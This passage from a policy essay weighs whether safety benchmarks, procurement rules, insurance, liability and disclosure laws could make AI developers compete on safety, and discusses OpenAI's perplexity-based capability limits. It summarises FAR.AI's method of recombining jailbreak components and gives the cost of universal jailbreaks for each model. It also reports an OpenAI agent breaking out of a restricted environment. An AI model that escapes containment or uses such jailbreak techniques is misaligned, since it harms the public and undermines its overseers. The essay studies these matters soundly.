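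The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Seven experts reviewed evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. In the July edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4), and Mistral got the lowest, an F (0.33). xAI and DeepSeek also failed.

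Even the winner's C+ is so far below the top of this scale that it gives the company little to advertise. A low percentage on a hard coding test can look good if a rival scored lower, but most people know from school that a C+ is a mediocre grade. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

The July index uses evidence only up to June 3, before Anthropic launched Fable 5. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index is more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products. It could still help a bank signing a three-year contract with an AI company, since the bank will probably use several of that company's models in that time.

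In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a ranking that estimates the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into building blocks, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

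A jailbreak that worked in every subject tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, the strongest safeguards cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest.

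The price of finding a jailbreak is easy to understand and, unlike a refusal rate, has no maximum. But testers who find no jailbreak learn only a minimum price, so FAR.AI would have to spend more to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices also assume a low-effort attacker. Against some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI warns that the lack of a known universal jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure.

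Artificial Analysis's hallucination test measures something buyers want for themselves. It makes a weak advertisement, though, because a model can do well on accuracy and badly on hallucination rate, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Vals AI's scores with and without fallback answers are also useful to buyers, but they measure how much performance a customer loses to safeguards, not what the safeguards prevent. For Fable 5.1, that loss was about one point on the Vals Index.

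Smaller projects have tried to combine several risks into one ranking. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard, announced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, ranks models by average score on separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. EuroSafeAI offers a "Safe AI Certificate" based on subjects such as human rights and support for democracy. In preliminary results from early 2026, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A with 81 points and GPT-5.5 a B with 76.

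EuroSafeAI's totals also show a problem with averages. They match the mean of three component scores, and the top five models all scored 100 on the same component, which raises their totals without distinguishing between them. On the other two components alone, Sonnet 4.6 would have 71 points and GPT-5.5 would have 63.5.

The table compares the main efforts with the six conditions. It includes Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, which Anthropic used to advertise Claude Opus 4.5.

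| Effort | Same test for rivals | Outside tester | Room at the top | Hidden or renewed questions | Easy to understand | Buyer gains directly | Featured in a launch post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons AILuminate | Yes | Mostly | Some | Hidden, but named results are old | Yes | Partly | No known case |
| Future of Life Institute index | Same indicators | Yes | Plenty | New evidence each edition | Yes | Seldom | No known case |
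| Artificial Analysis hallucination rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly hidden | Partly | Yes | No known case |
| Vals AI scores with and without fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies by test | Yes | Yes, but they measure usefulness | No known case |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Yes | Yes | Yes, but two models tie | Some attacks withheld | Yes | Seldom | No known case |
| Gray Swan prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Running out | Attacks come from contests | Yes | Yes | Claude Opus 4.5 |

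FAR.AI's leaderboard meets nearly every condition except the one about the buyer. The $14,000 cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 doesn't improve the service an honest company gets from it. Choosing Fable 5 doesn't do much to protect the public either, since an attacker can use Grok instead. FAR.AI itself argues that the security of the whole field depends on the weakest model people can reach. A better test can't solve that problem, so somebody would have to give buyers or developers another reason to care about the result.

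### Could purchasing rules create demand?

A government can refuse to buy models that fail a safety test. FAR.AI suggests that public contracts require models to meet its minimum standard, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require independent safety audits from their suppliers, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence.

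If an agency had required in July that a universal jailbreak cost at least $5,000 to find, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would not have. If a developer could meet the standard by spending $20 million, and government contracts would then bring it $40 million in profit, it would have reason to do the work even if no private customer had heard of FAR.AI. The model's other users would also get the stronger safeguards.

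Such a rule would give a developer no reason to go beyond $5,000. An agency could instead award points for safety when it compares bids, as it does for price, giving a model at $14,000 an advantage over one at $6,000. That would require a test that can rank the strongest models.

Existing rules are much weaker. In December 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies that buy language models to obtain documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. The office was mainly concerned with political bias and set no minimum safety score. The requirement makes it harder to sell to the government without a model card, but a developer could fill the card with results from its own tests.

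Governments also have priorities other than safety. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, a developer might doubt that government buyers will reward caution.

### What could insurers and courts do?

An insurer can learn things about a model that no single customer could. In the earlier example, most customers of a defenceless agent never met an attack, because only one document in 10,000 contained planted instructions. An insurer that covered 1,000 such customers, with 1,000 documents each, would expect to see

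1,000 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 100

attacks. It could charge more to cover that agent than a resistant one, and customers would see the difference as a price. They wouldn't have to understand prompt injection or read a system card.

A model may be obsolete before insurers have collected enough claims to judge it, so they would have to rely partly on tests. They are also badly placed to cover the largest risks, because one attack with a biological weapon could cost more than an insurer owns.

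No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires developers to insure against harm their models cause. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. If insurers exclude AI altogether, developers can't get a discount for safer models. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle the insurers' requests quickly and recommend that public contracts require developers to have explicit cover for AI risks.

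Liability could make developers care about people who aren't their customers. Take the earlier case in which each customer who switches to a safer model prevents $100 of harm to the public, and the safer model costs $5 more to provide. If courts made the developer pay just 5% of that harm, the safer model would save it

0.05 × $100 = $5

for each customer, enough to cover the extra cost. The customer would not need to pay more or know anything about safety.

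A victim who sues may not be able to prove which model an attacker used, or that the attacker couldn't have carried out the attack without it. A developer also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst harms.

Some legal claims over defective software will soon be easier to bring in Europe. A revised directive requires EU countries to treat software as a product if it is placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. American courts mostly apply older state laws on negligence and defective products.

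Lawsuits don't produce a safety score, because a court looks at one injury and not at how a model compares with its rivals. But lawyers on both sides would want evidence about what a reasonable developer could have prevented. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found had a known defence that other developers were already using, and a victim's lawyer could use that to argue that the harm was preventable.

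### Do the disclosure laws produce comparable numbers?

Three sets of rules require the largest developers to report on safety, and none makes them report the same measurements.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers report | Comparable numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | A full risk report to the EU's AI Office on each of the most capable models, with a public summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | No, and buyers may see only the summary |
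| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk tests and results with each new model | No, each developer chooses its tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No |

The European code comes closest to an independent check, because developers that sign it normally have to bring in outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law. But only the regulator reads the evaluations in full, so they can't help buyers choose.

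In California, a large developer must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its tests. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. These reports could eventually provide a count of incidents for each company. But a developer with more users or better monitoring would probably report more incidents, so the count would be a poor measure of safety.

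The laws also concentrate on the harms that buyers have least reason to pay to prevent. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer could comply without publishing anything about invented facts or stolen emails. It is sensible for the laws to leave such problems to customers, who already have a reason to ask about their own emails, but the reports are therefore unlikely to become sales material.

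Lawmakers could also require developers to publish their results on a named test run by an approved outsider. Developers could then no longer withhold a bad result or avoid one by not testing. A test written into a statute would soon be out of date, so the law would have to let a technical body replace the questions.

The Future of Life Institute found that developers published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. So the laws seem to get developers to publish more, but not yet in a form that lets anyone compare developers.

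### Would developers game a safety score?

If safety scores helped sell models, developers would probably game them, as they do with capability scores. A developer could test many versions and submit the one that happens to score highest, or train a model on the practice questions. A tester can make both harder by buying access as an ordinary customer, testing the version on sale, and publishing every result.

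Using both public and hidden questions helps testers detect whether a model was trained on the public ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 24 of AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts and 120 of the 12,000 hidden ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, a fivefold gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer has probably trained the model on the practice set. The tester could publish the gap next to the grade.

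Developers can also improve what a test measures at the expense of what it leaves out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. If only one aspect counted towards the headline score, a developer would have a reason to sacrifice the rest. Showing a model's worst category beside its overall score would reduce that incentive.

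A safety score alone rewards a model for refusing everything, so testers also need to report usefulness. How they combine the two scores matters. A model that refused every request would score 100% for safety and 0% for usefulness. Averaging those scores would give it a respectable-looking 50%, while multiplying them would give it zero.

Multiplication can hide a real difference, though. In Anthropic's test of coding requests, Mythos 5 refused fewer of the malicious ones than Opus 4.8 did but completed more of the legitimate ones. The combined scores, for Mythos 5 and then Opus 4.8, are

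0.90 × 0.996 = 0.896

0.95 × 0.948 = 0.901

These are almost the same, but a security firm tired of refusals would prefer Mythos 5, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public might prefer Opus 4.8. Two numbers side by side would help both of them more than one combined score, and would still fit in a launch table.

### Would a good score give false assurance?

A customer may take a high safety score to mean that nothing will go wrong. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks, using methods fixed in advance. Only 34% included a clear statement of their blind spots. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

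Some of the confusion comes from scores that give no idea how often a failure will happen in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 - refusal rate) × share of real requests

The 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, which sounds like a small difference. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm came up in 0.05% of requests and hate in 0.14%. The estimates are then

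0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011

0.049 × 0.0014 = 0.000069

or about 11 harmful answers per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate. A purchasing manager can do more with "69 in a million" than with "95.1%", provided that the company's users resemble the people in those conversations.

Few people ask about weapons, so they would barely affect a score weighted only by how often each topic comes up. The tester would also have to weigh how bad each failure is. Of the 210 benchmarks, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. There may be no neutral way to decide how many insults equal one dangerous answer about a virus, so it seems better to report severe risks separately.

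An audit can cover things that a benchmark misses, such as whether a company protects its models from theft or uses them safely in its own offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels in practice. The group recommends the first level, roughly today's best practice, for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading companies.

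Under their proposal, a finding would also lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer held. For Fable 5, a result could have been withdrawn when Anthropic added a new classifier. A simple version would be to put an expiry date beside each safety score, which would stop companies from advertising a test of a model that has since changed.

Auditors who depend on developers for their income may judge them too leniently, and critics have the same worry about Arena. Brundage and colleagues recommend making auditors disclose their financial ties, stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and setting up a public body to audit the auditors. These safeguards would make audits slower and more expensive, and the delay matters when a model may lead its rivals for only a few months.

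### Should safety results decide how capable a model may be?

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a use for safety evidence that doesn't depend on customers. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would share these limits and have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one.

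Such a rule could make safety results very valuable. A developer that proved its safeguards first could move on to a stronger model while its rivals waited. It could then report the best capability scores in its launch post, and customers who cared only about capability would unknowingly reward its safety work.

To set the limits, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

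perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss would be 2.08 and its perplexity 8. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below until they had adequate safeguards.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomes the figures but points out that models split text into tokens differently, which makes companies' scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are

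e^(200/100) = 7.4

e^(200/80) = 12.2

The second model looks much weaker but isn't. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but companies would also have to use the same test passages and make sure no model had trained on them.

The other problem Mowshowitz raises, that perplexity measures only pretraining, is harder to fix. OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed most of it.

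Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast a model's strength, but argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

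Developers want their models to look as capable as possible in launch posts, but Kaplan's objection implies that a limit would give them a reason to make models look less capable than they are. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and add the missing ability through reinforcement learning, which wouldn't change the official measure. A limit would be harder to evade if it also covered the finished model's performance on hidden tasks, but testers would then have to make sure that the model was really trying.

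OpenAI's supporters can reply that an imperfect shared limit is better than none. According to Constantin, OpenAI says one of its agents broke out of a restricted environment in September, and the company responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, at "a real competitive cost". A shared rule would spread that burden among competitors. But the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify the consequences of breaking the rule. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, so a new voluntary promise may not persuade many people.

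Developers would also need to measure whether their safeguards were good enough to pass a limit. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If each company judged that for itself, it would again be marking its own work, and a pass would allow it to build a stronger model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes one possible check, a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Those evaluators could compare companies only if Anthropic's rivals let them in too.
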